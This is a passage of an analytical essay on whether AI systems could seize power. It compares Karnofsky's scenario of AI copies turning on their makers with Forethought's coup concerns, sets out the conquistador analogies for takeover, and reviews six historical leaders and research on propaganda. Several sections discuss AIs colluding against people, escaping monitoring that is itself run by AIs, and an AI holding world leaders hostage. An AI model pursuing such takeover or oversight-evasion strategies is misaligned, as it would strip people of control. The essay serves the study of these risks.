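But AI does not have to obey every order. Developers could train it to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, as Forethought recommends. Forethought also recommends rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough military AI to seize power, and rules that require armies to use systems from several developers. A robot that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than human soldiers, who sometimes obey them.

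It would be hard to decide which orders an AI should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and generals may not want a machine to settle the question. A determined leader could also try to remove the safeguards before acting. Forethought still thinks the safeguards would help, because many would-be dictators act only when they see an easy chance. So whether AI weakens or strengthens the power to refuse depends largely on what people decide before they hand over the work.

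### Whether a person or the AI is in charge

Karnofsky and Forethought both imagine AI doing the work of human followers. In Karnofsky's story, the copies disobey the people who built them, but in most of Forethought's scenarios the AI is too obedient, and the danger comes from the person giving the orders.

This affects how likely each danger is. Many people in history have wanted to rule a country and would have used robot soldiers if they had had any. Nobody has comparable evidence about what future AIs will want, so anyone warning of an AI takeover must also argue that AIs would seek power. Karnofsky deliberately leaves that argument for later.

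The choice of defences depends on whether the copies might revolt or a person might use them to stage a coup. Making AI more obedient would reduce the risk of a revolt, but it could make a coup easier if the AI obeyed only one person. Training AI to refuse bad orders would help against a human plotter, but people would then have to trust its judgement of which orders are bad. Monitoring helps against either threat only if the plotter does not control the monitors.

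The two dangers can also combine. A leader might seize power with AI systems that he believed were loyal to him but that had their own goals. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed for a time, until the AIs took power from the leader, who had unknowingly acted as their proxy.

### Rival states, rival AIs and the physical world

Karnofsky says little about what governments would do while a company built up an enormous population of AIs. The critic who estimated the cost of the training run thinks this is a serious omission. The United States and China might each see the other's lead in AI as a threat to its survival. The critic guesses that the first country to develop human-level AI would be the only one with it for six months to two years, and that a rival might sabotage or attack its computers before then. Governments might also put the copies to work on drones, satellites and mines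 instead of the research and financial trading that Karnofsky describes.

Rivalry of this kind would make it harder for AIs to multiply undisturbed, but it could help them in other ways. To protect its AI from attack, a government might build a fortified site with its own power supply, which would give Karnofsky's AIs the kind of base they need. The country in second place would also be tempted to rush, making it less likely to notice that its AI was unsafe.

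The same critic doubts that anyone could make good use of so many copies so quickly. A manager who suddenly received a million employees would have no jobs ready for them and no way to supervise them. Inventions also have to pass through prototypes, factories, trials and regulators before they are worth anything, and extra copies on a server can do little to speed up some of these steps. These objections have partial answers. Scientists can divide research into separate projects more easily than banks can divide much of their work, AIs could supervise other AIs, and companies would have had years of practice with weaker systems. Companies already seem to be getting that practice, judging by the 30,000 agents at Anthropic.

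Copies of AI would also need robots, because software on a server cannot guard a building or arrest anyone. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. At that price, a robot would be far cheaper than a soldier, but before it could do a soldier's job, engineers would have to solve the problems with worn-out elbows and clumsy hands that Lee described.

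Many people hope that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people, since the outcome would then depend on how many AIs there were and what they controlled. Commenters on his argument think he assumes the hardest part, which is getting the AIs to join forces. AIs with different owners would need a way to tell whether they could trust each other, and their owners could probably use the same methods to check on them. If the AIs made plans by email, for instance, an investigator could pose as another AI and ask to join. Karnofsky answered a similar objection by saying that people should not assume oversight will work so well.

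Another commenter compared the copies to slaves, whose revolts have usually failed, and expected people to take obvious precautions. Arendt pointed out that masters were better organised than their slaves, though outnumbered by them. The comparison would be less reassuring if people relied on AIs to run their communications, operate their weapons and watch other AIs for signs of revolt, because the organisation that kept AIs under control would then consist largely of AIs.

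The critic who raised the problem of geopolitics still found an AI takeover plausible and did not think it required hundreds of millions of copies. A few thousand copies controlling an army's weapons could be more dangerous than far more copies writing software, just as a few battalions in the capital have sometimes mattered more than the rest of the army.

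## Six historical leaders and what they had besides words

These arguments all rest on assumptions about how past leaders got people to act for them. The leaders compared here are Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Lenin, the Chinese rebel Hong Xiuquan, the Xhosa prophet Nongqawuse, the Spanish conquerors Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro (treated as one case), and Shoko Asahara, who led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. They differ in what they started with, how they reached people, which organisations and allies helped them, and whether a crisis had come first.

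### Hitler

Hitler was still on the German army's payroll in September 1919, when his superiors sent him to observe the German Workers' Party, a tiny nationalist group in Munich. He joined it, drew crowds as a beer-hall speaker and became its leader in 1921. Two years later he tried to seize power by force. The police fired on his marchers, who scattered, and he went to prison.

The party Hitler rebuilt had branches across Germany, newspapers and a uniformed force, but in May 1928 it won only 2.6 per cent of the national vote. In July 1932, when the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work, it won 37.3 per cent. Hitler was a gifted speaker throughout, so his speaking ability can't explain a fourteenfold rise in four years. The comparison is imperfect because Prussia, the largest German state, banned him from speaking in public until September 1928, and his party was better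 organised by 1932.

Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and in November 1932 his party's share of the vote fell to 33.1 per cent. He became chancellor in January 1933 because a few conservative politicians, chiefly the former chancellor Franz von Papen, persuaded President Hindenburg to appoint him. They gave the Nazis three cabinet seats, including Hitler's own, and expected to control him.

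After that, he could command people he had never persuaded. He took over a working civil service and police, and from August 1934 every soldier swore an oath to him personally. About 17 million men served in the German armed forces during the war. His regime deliberately killed at least 11 million civilians and prisoners, including about six million Jews, and the war in Europe killed about 40 million people in all. He lost power only when the Allied armies destroyed his state.

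### Lenin

Lenin spent most of the years from 1900 to 1917 abroad, writing for a small revolutionary party and quarrelling with its other leaders. In January 1917 he told an audience in Zurich that older people like him might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar fell less than two months later, after two and a half years of war, and Lenin had no part in his overthrow.

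The German government, which wanted Russia out of the war, let Lenin cross its territory to get home. His party, the Bolsheviks, had tens of thousands of members when the tsar fell and several hundred thousand by the autumn. The party was disciplined and promised peace, and the garrison in the capital would no longer fight for Russia's government. Leon Trotsky and a committee of the council of workers and soldiers directed the seizure of the city's bridges, railway stations and telephone exchange, and few troops resisted.

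The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in the national election that followed, and Lenin closed the new assembly after one day. Like Hitler, he had gained control of the capital's institutions before most of the country supported him. He then conscripted an army of about five million and staffed it with tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers. His government threatened to punish the families of any officers who deserted.

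Between seven and twelve million people died in the civil war, most of them civilians killed by hunger and disease. Lenin's opponents share responsibility for these deaths. A series of strokes ended his rule, and he died in 1924, but the state he founded lasted until 1991.

### Hong Xiuquan

Hong was a village schoolteacher in southern China who failed the imperial civil service examinations four times. During an illness in 1837 he had visions, which he later interpreted with the help of a Christian pamphlet. He concluded that he was the younger brother of Jesus and had a mission to rid China of demons, and he came to count its Manchu rulers among them.

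Hong's friend Feng Yunshan did much of the early organising. Feng founded the God Worshipping Society in the hills of Guangxi province while Hong was at home in Guangdong. When Hong came to see it in 1847, he found about 2,000 followers. Many were Hakka, a minority in a violent feud with their neighbours over land. The region also suffered from bandits and famine, and the state gave little protection, so people had practical as well as spiritual reasons to join an armed religious community.

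Hong had between 10,000 and 30,000 followers when they rebelled in early 1851. Two years later they captured Nanjing and made it their capital, with an army that some estimates put at more than a million. Its chief commander was Yang Xiuqing, a former charcoal burner who went into trances and spoke as God the Father, which made it hard for Hong to overrule him. In 1856 Hong's allies murdered Yang and perhaps 20,000 of his followers, and the movement never fully recovered.

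Armies that provincial officials had raised for the dynasty, with some British and French help, took Nanjing in July 1864, a few weeks after Hong died. Most estimates of the deaths in this war, the Taiping Rebellion, are between 20 and 30 million, but they range from 10 million to more than 70 million. Hunger and disease killed most of the victims.

Hong came closer than Hitler or Lenin to creating a following from an idea alone, since he inherited no party and nobody handed him a government. But while the idea was largely his, the organisation came largely from Feng and the military command from Yang. Someone who modelled an AI on Hong would have to ask where it would find people to do Feng's and Yang's jobs, or whether copies of it could do them.

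### Nongqawuse and the cattle-killing

Nongqawuse had fewer resources than any of the others. She was an orphan of about fifteen who lived near the Gxarha River, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. In April 1856 she said that she had met the spirits of ancestors while scaring birds from her uncle's crops. She said they had told her that if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting, the dead would rise, new cattle and grain would appear, and the spirits would sweep the European settlers into the sea.

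Her uncle Mhlakaza, a diviner, doubted her until he recognised his dead brother in her description of one of the spirits. He then interpreted her visions for others and took the girl's message to Sarhili, the Xhosa king, whose support gave it something like the authority of a royal order.

According to South African History Online, the Xhosa had already lost a war against the Cape Colony in 1853, their political structures had broken up, and missionaries and European technology were testing their beliefs. A cattle disease called lungsickness was also destroying their herds. The historian Jeff Peires, in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987), puts the loss at more than 100,000 animals. He argues that the movement owed its form to this epidemic. Many Xhosa thought that witchcraft had contaminated the sick cattle, and that these animals had to die before they could infect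 the pure new ones. Nongqawuse's message therefore went only a little beyond what people already believed.

The promise also depended on everyone, because the dead would not rise for anyone if some families kept their cattle. According to a 1990 review of Peires's book in the journal *Contree*, the expected day came and went several times, and some believers lost faith. Many others blamed the people who had not killed their cattle, or who had secretly kept a few, so each disappointment led to more cattle being killed. Failed predictions that would normally discredit a prophet gave these believers a reason to put pressure on their neighbours.

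Peires (1986) reports in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* that about 15 per cent of the Xhosa refused to kill their cattle. He found that no single factor among lungsickness, politics, religion, kinship, age and gender explained who believed. The Xhosa called believers "soft", meaning that they submitted to the common will, and unbelievers "hard", meaning that they pursued their own ends even at others' expense. Peires thought the believers were those still committed to the old ethic of mutual aid. If he is right, many killed their cattle out of loyalty to their neighbours as well as faith in the prophecy.

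The Xhosa slaughtered more than 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The *Contree* review reports that the population of British Kaffraria, the colony next to Sarhili's land, fell from 105,000 to 37,500 during 1857 through death and migration. Other accounts put the lower figure below 27,000. By the end of that year, more than 29,000 Xhosa had registered for work in the Cape Colony. The movement ended because the food ran out and the dead had not risen, not because anyone defeated it.

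Colonial officials claimed that Xhosa chiefs had planned the killing to drive their hungry people into war, while many Xhosa believed that Sir George Grey, the Cape's governor, had tricked them. Peires rejects both theories, and the *Contree* reviewer finds him convincing. His book was still the only book-length narrative of the movement in 2022, according to the University of Cape Town's *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life* (2022), so much of what is widely known about it comes from one historian. Others dispute some of his findings. He identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliat, a former servant of an Anglican archdeacon, which would explain the Christian elements in the prophecy, but Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls this identification a delusion.

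The Books Page's *Gripping new look at the horror of the amaXhosa cattle killing* (2025) reviews a newer book that again accuses Grey. Its author, Nicholas, thinks Sarhili accepted the vision partly out of anger at what the colonists had done, including the killing of his father, Hintsa. An opinion article in the Daily Maverick (2025) argues that the Xhosa culled their cattle to stop the disease from spreading. If so, the prophecy mattered less, but the disease doesn't explain why people also destroyed their corn and left their fields unplanted.

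*Nxele, Ntsikana and the origins of the Xhosa religious reaction* (Peires, 1979) compares two earlier Xhosa prophets, one who urged resistance to the colonists and one who preached submission. Peires suggests that outside pressure shaped their messages more than inner revelation did, and that the popular mood affected their reputations more than anything they said.

Nongqawuse is the best evidence among the six that words can cause a disaster without money, weapons or office. But only the colonial government gained control through her prophecy, by taking advantage of the famine. Her case is therefore evidence about mass death, but little help in understanding how an AI could seize a state.

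### Cortés and Pizarro

The conquistadors come up often in arguments about AI because so few of them brought down such large empires. Kokotajlo (2020) wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* in response to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined before it could take over.

Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He marched to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and won allies on the way among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He then took the emperor hostage and governed through him. In 1520 the city's people rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his army or less.

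Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A plague had swept through the empire, and the emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and captured him. For several months Pizarro gave orders through him. He then killed Atahualpa and ruled with the help of Inca generals and a puppet emperor.

Kokotajlo adds a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

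According to Kokotajlo, all three had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He thinks the rest of their success came from strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they gained through experience. In a follow-up, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. By analogy, an AI might need only about the same advantage in cunning over its opponents as Cortés had over his. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that end up in charge afterwards.

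The talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a "diplomatic process" of convincing people to obey. The conqueror offers himself as a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning an option people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. He doesn't have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. This argument about coordination fits Hume's view that rulers depend on opinion.

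Critics replied that the conquerors won these wars because of disease. Smallpox killed much of the local population but few Spaniards, who had grown up with it. It also killed an Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war. Kokotajlo answered that if a small force could conquer a region 10,000 times its size after disease had removed 90 per cent of that region's strength, the force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size.

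One critic objected that a society's strength does not shrink in proportion to its population, because a society that loses 90 per cent of its people may also lose its chain of command and stop functioning. This is a good objection if the losses were that large, since 100,000 people who cannot organise may be weaker than 1,000 who can. Kokotajlo replied that only about half the population had died by the time of the conquests. The Black Death may have killed a similar share of Europeans, but he did not expect to find that small bands of foreigners had taken over European kingdoms afterwards.

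Disease also struck at different points in the two conquests. Cortés had already captured the Aztec emperor and won his most important allies before smallpox arrived. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquest, Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50 per cent. To his credit, he had predicted the first of these conclusions, but he also judged for himself whether he had been right. In Peru, the epidemic and the civil war came before Pizarro, so nobody can observe how he would have done against a healthy and united empire.

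Kokotajlo first responded to his critics by adding the caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but he withdrew it after reading three history books. Dropping it seems reasonable for Mexico, where Cortés benefited more from old hatreds than from sudden chaos, but less reasonable for Peru. He had also argued that the caveat hardly weakened his case, since wars and rebellions are common.

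Other objections concern how much the Spaniards' own abilities contributed. A critic of the follow-up wrote that Cortés and Pizarro relied on local allies to destroy fairly new and very unpopular empires, and that the Spanish did much worse against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states. The allies also had their own aims. The people of Tlaxcala, for example, used the Spaniards against an old enemy, and Spain afterwards treated them better than its other subjects. Another commenter cited a military historian who puts Native American military technology thousands of years behind the Old World's. If that is right, the Spaniards had a large technological advantage, and cunning explains less of their success. Kokotajlo came to rank horses as the Spaniards' most important technology and thought the small fleet they built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary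 for victory.

Taking a ruler hostage would appeal to an AI with few resources. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later essay, imagines an AI seizing control of a summit of world leaders and forcing them to surrender. But a captive ruler is useful only while people obey him. The Aztecs eventually stopped obeying theirs, chose another, and drove the Spaniards out. Modern states have rules for replacing a leader who can't govern, so hostage-taking would probably work less well on them than it did on the Incas.

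Kokotajlo's examples count against the idea that a conqueror must start stronger than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence about an AI of human intelligence, because the conquistadors had steel, horses, the backing of a feared empire and years of experience. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might replace this experience in an AI, but an AI of only human intelligence would need another substitute.

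### Shoko Asahara

Asahara was a partially blind yoga teacher who started a small class in Tokyo in 1984. His group became the religion Aum Shinrikyo, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, many more in Russia, and hundreds of millions of dollars. More than a thousand members had given up their possessions to live in its communes. They included chemists, doctors, engineers and a physicist, some of whom killed people when he told them to.

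Asahara could not win over the public. In 1990, he and 24 of his followers ran for the Japanese parliament, and all of them lost. He got 1,783 votes. Japan was rich and at peace, its government worked, and nobody in power wanted him as an ally. He turned increasingly to prophecies of the end of the world and to weapons that might bring it about.

Aum tried biological weapons first. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop, but they had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. They had more success with the nerve gas sarin and began building a plant meant to produce 70 tonnes of it. In June 1994 they killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, they hurriedly made an impure batch. Five men carried it onto the Tokyo underground in plastic bags and pierced the bags with sharpened umbrellas. The attack killed 13 people and injured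 thousands.

Police arrested Asahara two months later. A court convicted him over 27 deaths, though death tolls that include victims who died years later are slightly higher. Japan executed him in 2018.

This case only partly fits Kelly's argument that a villain's helpers will refuse. Aum's scientists did not refuse or report their leader, though they knew exactly what they were making. The difficulty of making and spreading the weapons limited the number of deaths. If an AI could give such a group competent technical advice, the members' willingness would matter more than it did in 1995.

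### The six cases compared

| Leader | Started with | Reached people through | Organisation | Crisis beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Army pay and a talent for speaking | Rallies, newspapers and, once in power, state radio | Took over a tiny party and built it up, then inherited a state | Defeat in war, then the Depression |
| Lenin | A small party in exile | Pamphlets, newspapers and party members | Built a party, then seized a state | World war and the fall of the tsar |
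| Hong | A teacher's education and his visions | Preaching, mostly by others | A religious society founded by a friend | Feuds, banditry and famine |
| Nongqawuse | Nothing except her uncle's support | Her uncle, then the king and chiefs | Existing Xhosa chiefdoms | Defeat in war, loss of land and cattle disease |
| Cortés and Pizarro | About 500 and 168 soldiers | Interpreters, negotiation and captive emperors | Small companies of soldiers, then local armies | Resentment of Aztec rule; plague and civil war in Peru |
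| Asahara | A yoga class | Teaching, books and videos | Built a wealthy cult | None on a national scale |

| Leader | Force and allies | People who acted together | Deaths | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Party militia, conservative politicians, then police and army | About 17 million in the armed forces | At least 11 million deliberately killed; about 40 million in the European war | Defeat by the Allies |
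| Lenin | Rebellious soldiers, German help, then a conscript army | About 5 million in the Red Army | 7–12 million in the civil war | His illness; the state survived him |
| Hong | His own army | Perhaps more than a million | Usually 20–30 million; some estimates 10 million or over 70 million | Defeat by armies loyal to the dynasty |
| Nongqawuse | The king's authority | About 85 per cent of the Xhosa, probably 100,000 people or more | About 40,000 | Famine and failed prophecies |
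| Cortés and Pizarro | Steel, horses, cannons and local allies | 80,000–200,000 allies at Tenochtitlan | Roughly 100,000–240,000 at Tenochtitlan; millions more from disease | The Spanish crown took over what they had won |
| Asahara | Home-made chemical weapons | About 10,000 members in Japan, few of them involved in the attacks | Just under 30 | Arrest |

Ranking the cases by how many people acted together gives roughly the same order as ranking them by how many died, with Hitler at the top and Asahara at the bottom. This is partly because a government can both conscript millions of people and wage a long war. The death totals also include people whom the leader's enemies killed.

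Persuasion seems to have mattered most near the beginning. Hitler's party had about 850,000 members when he became chancellor, and his armed forces later drew on roughly 20 times as many men. Lenin's army was more than ten times the size of the party that seized power. Most of the later recruits had little choice. An AI as persuasive as these leaders might therefore attract a first group of supporters, but it would still need political office, an army or robots to reach the numbers that made the dictators deadly.

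Of the six leaders, only Asahara had no crisis to exploit, and he never came close to power. This fits the idea that charisma needs the right situation, but one case can't establish it. Asahara was also strange, secretive and uninterested in compromise, and any of these could have kept voters away even in a depression.

Comparing the six leaders also can't settle whether ability matters less than coordination. All of them had human minds, so their abilities varied within a narrow range, while the number of people they mobilized varied more than a thousandfold. The number of people will therefore appear to explain nearly all the difference in their results, just as height seems unimportant to success in basketball if you compare only players who are equally tall. The result might be different if the group included someone with far more than human ability.

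### The leaders who failed

These cases are famous because they succeeded, or because they failed in a way that killed people, so they are a poor guide to how often such attempts work. Most of the leaders were helped by a crisis, and many dictators are ambitious, but neither fact shows how often people with the same advantage succeed. Hitler's party was one of many small nationalist groups in Germany after the First World War, and few people today could name the leaders of the others.

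Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his argument. He points out that three great conquests by people from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so there were no failed conquests of similar empires there to leave out. And before he had heard of Afonso, he had predicted that a third example would exist. These points make luck a less plausible explanation, but they don't remove the bias that comes from searching for successful conquerors.

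When someone at his talk asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. The count should also include his critic's examples of the Maya, Japan and China, where Europeans of the same period achieved much less.

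A fairer test would start with everyone who had the same advantages, such as a disciplined party in a country that had just lost a war, and count how many took power. Nobody has done this for all prophets and would-be dictators, and it would be difficult because most of those who failed left few records. Asahara is the only one of the six who never gained a mass following, and he would be as obscure as those failures if his followers had never made sarin.

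## How much speeches, radio and individual leaders have changed events

The careers of six famous leaders can't show how much their words achieved, because each leader also had other advantages. Hitler's party gained votes while he was speaking to enormous crowds, but unemployment was also rising. To separate such causes, researchers look for differences created by chance. A hill may block a radio signal from one village but not the next, or an assassin may kill one ruler and narrowly miss another. If the two villages or countries were otherwise alike, any later difference probably comes from the broadcast or the death.

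Comparing villages that could hear a station with villages that couldn't will miss any effect the station had on the whole country.

### Hitler's campaign speeches

Modern research on election campaigns began partly as a response to Hitler. The refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld worried that propaganda could manipulate voters at will, so he surveyed people in an Ohio county during the 1940 presidential election. He found that the campaign mostly activated preferences they already had. But American presidential candidates usually have similar resources, so their efforts may cancel out. Hitler gave far more speeches than his rivals, so his campaign should be among the most likely to show a large effect.

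Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, tested the effect of Hitler's campaign speeches. They documented 455 of his public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. Total attendance was at least 4.5 million, counting people each time they came.

Simply comparing the places Hitler visited with the places he didn't would be misleading, because he chose where to go. He favoured areas with many voters and, from 1932, places near an airfield. His party tended to do worse in cities, so his speeches could look useless because he gave them where votes were hard to win. Selb and Munzert estimated each county's chance of a visit from factors like these, including visits by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited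 one that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how much the Nazi vote had changed in each since the previous election. A county counted as visited if its main town lay within ten kilometres of a speech. They left out the surrounding areas, since people there might have travelled to listen.

The table gives the changes in percentage points of all eligible voters. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals.

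| Election | Change in similar places without a visit | Change in places with a visit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +13.1 | +0.4 (−2.0 to +2.8) |
| Presidential run-off, April 1932 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +1.2 (+0.2 to +2.2) |
| July 1932 | +19.3 | +17.0 | −2.3 (−4.1 to −0.5) |
| November 1932 | −4.9 | −4.7 | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |
| March 1933 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +0.5 (−0.9 to +1.9) |

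In 1930 the Nazi share of the vote rose by about 13 percentage points whether or not Hitler had spoken in the area. The estimated effect of a visit in that election is uncertain and might have been almost 3 points, but that is still less than a quarter of the rise. Repeated visits and bigger crowds made no clear difference either.

The only gain that stands out is in the presidential run-off of April 1932, when Hitler won an extra 1.2 points in the places he visited. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances. Speeches probably work best in a contest this unusually short and one-sided. Hitler still lost by about 16 points, far more than he gained from his visits.

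I am wary of reading much into even this gain. The same reasoning would imply that his speeches before the July 1932 election lost his party about twice as many votes as it gained here, in the period when it grew fastest. It seems more likely that the paired counties still differed in ways nobody recorded. The run-off result is also based on only 52 counties.

Hitler's early speeches may have held down turnout for reasons that had little to do with persuasion. Turnout rose between the 1928 and 1930 elections, but by 2.4 points less in the places he had visited than in similar places he hadn't, and the Communists seem to have suffered most. Selb and Munzert link this to the violence that accompanied Nazi events, which may have frightened opponents into staying at home.

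The study's main weakness is that nobody knows who heard the speeches or how those people voted. The comparison also misses anything the speeches did for the party as a whole. If a speech in Munich moved a rich man to donate, the money could pay for leaflets in counties that Hitler never visited. Selb and Munzert accept that his speeches may have raised funds, attracted members or made the party look energetic. Police reports show that attendance at party meetings fell markedly in the years when several German states banned him from speaking, though the German economy was also doing better then, which may have contributed to the fall. Hitler's speeches may therefore have done more to build the party organisation than to win over voters directly.

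Some evidence suggests that the Nazi organisation could win votes without Hitler. According to Selb and Munzert, Dieter Ohr found that the Nazi vote in Hesse rose more between 1930 and 1931 in communities where the party had held local events. Hitler had not spoken in any of them. But the party may have held more events where it was already becoming popular.

### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

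Until 1933 Hitler had to rely on rallies because the government kept him off the radio. The same stations then switched from broadcasting against the Nazis to broadcasting for them within a few weeks, which makes it possible to test whether control of a channel matters.

In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) predicted the strength of the radio signal in each area and compared how the Nazi vote changed in areas with better and worse reception. While the democratic government was broadcasting political news in its own favour, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations broadcast for the Nazis instead, and by the election on 5 March the effect had reversed.

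Becoming chancellor gave Hitler control of the radio stations, and his opponents lost them. This was what changed in those five weeks. He had already been a famous speaker for a decade, and he did not become a better one in that time.

Areas with good reception may have differed from other areas in ways that also affected the vote, which weakens the comparison. The Nazis were also arresting and beating their opponents during the March campaign. This violence could explain the reversal only if it was worse where reception was better, which is possible because violence and good reception may both have been concentrated around cities.

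Adena and colleagues also found that, under the dictatorship that followed, radio helped the Nazi party recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Anti-Semitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, and had the opposite of the intended effect in places where there had been little of it.

### A radio priest without an office

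Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had a radio programme that reached tens of millions of Americans in the 1930s. Unlike Hitler, who was in power from 1933, Coughlin never held political office. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, then turned against him and backed William Lemke in the 1936 presidential election.

In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021), the economist Tianyi Wang estimated how Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote by comparing counties where geography happened to make the signal stronger or weaker. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between a typical county and a well-covered one, reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. Places with more exposure were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation.

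That is a large effect for one man's radio programme, and it could have decided a close election. But Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. Coughlin made some people like Roosevelt less, but very few of them voted for his own candidate, Lemke, who got less than 2 per cent of the national vote. Roosevelt was also a skilled broadcaster, and listeners could hear both men.

Wang's method cannot separate the effect of Coughlin's eloquence from that of his programme's reach. A duller speaker on the same stations might have lowered Roosevelt's vote share by one point or not at all. Coughlin's later career does show how much he depended on those stations. By 1940 new broadcasting rules had helped drive him off the air, and in 1942 his bishop ordered him to give up politics. He lived until 1979 without regaining his influence.

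### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Election results are only a mild test of how far words can influence people, since voting for someone takes little effort. In Rwanda in 1994 a radio station urged its listeners to kill their neighbours.

The station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, or RTLM. Members of Hutu Power, the extremist movement behind the genocide, set it up. It began broadcasting in July 1993, quickly became the most popular station in the country, and became the voice of the government once they took over in April 1994. It called Tutsis cockroaches, claimed that killing them was self-defence, and made it clear that nobody would punish the killers.

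In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) asked how many people in Rwanda joined the killing because of radio broadcasts that called for genocide. Because Rwanda is hilly, otherwise similar villages could have different reception. He compared how much of each village the signal reached with how many of its people the courts later prosecuted for violence. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with a 12 to 13 per cent rise in participation. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

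He estimated that RTLM caused about 10 per cent of all participation, or 51,000 of the people prosecuted. The average hides a large difference between organised and unorganised killers:

| | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militias and their accomplices | 77,000 | 22,000 | 29% |
| Other civilians | 432,000 | 29,000 | 7% |

Most of RTLM's effect on militia membership was indirect. About 6,000 of the additional members joined because their own village could receive the station, but 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such spread among civilians outside the militias. Drawing on other researchers' interviews with perpetrators, he suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of influential local people, who then recruited others face to face in nearby villages. If so, this recruiting nearly quadrupled the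 radio's effect on militia membership.

The station may have caused more than 10 per cent of the deaths, since the militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing. Nobody has measured this, because the court records give the number of perpetrators but not of victims.

These records are also the study's main weakness. The courts worked years after the genocide, and a village with more prosecutions did not necessarily have more killers. The total of 509,000 is more than twice Straus's estimate of the number of perpetrators, so the estimate of RTLM's share, 10 per cent, is more useful than the count of 51,000. If there were about 200,000 perpetrators and the same share applied, RTLM would have accounted for about 20,000 of them.

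Straus had earlier argued that the radio played a limited part, by spurring on some important people and reinforcing what local leaders were already saying. When an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study appeared, Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) pointed out that it might not contradict Straus. His main claim was that the broadcasts mattered "only when situated in a broader context of violence". The study's comparison of villages cannot disprove this, because every village was in a country whose government was organising a genocide. It can show what the radio added there, but not what the same broadcasts would have done in a country whose government arrested murderers.

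### Whether the radio changed minds

RTLM could have increased the killing without making anyone hate Tutsis more. A man who already wanted his neighbour's land might have held back for fear of prison until he heard on the radio that the government approved of killing Tutsis. Someone afraid to attack alone might have joined in after hearing a broadcast that he knew everyone else had heard too.

The second of these is coordination. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2012 working paper, also titled *Propaganda and Conflict*, presents a model in which mass media can increase violence by making it easier for people to act together, in addition to the content's direct effect on each listener. In Granovetter's terms, a public broadcast can lead people to expect that others will join, and those with low thresholds may then act before seeing anyone else act. A private letter with the same words would not have this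 effect, because the reader would not know who else had received one.

The broadcasts may have persuaded listeners to attack Tutsis, or shown them that the state would protect them if they did. In the second case, a better speaker without the state's backing could not have produced the same result. Yanagizawa-Drott found suggestive evidence that the broadcasts worked best where people had little education and where Tutsis were a small minority. This pattern fits both explanations, because less educated people may have been easier to persuade and attacking a small minority is less dangerous.

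### Mercier's case that propaganda mostly fails

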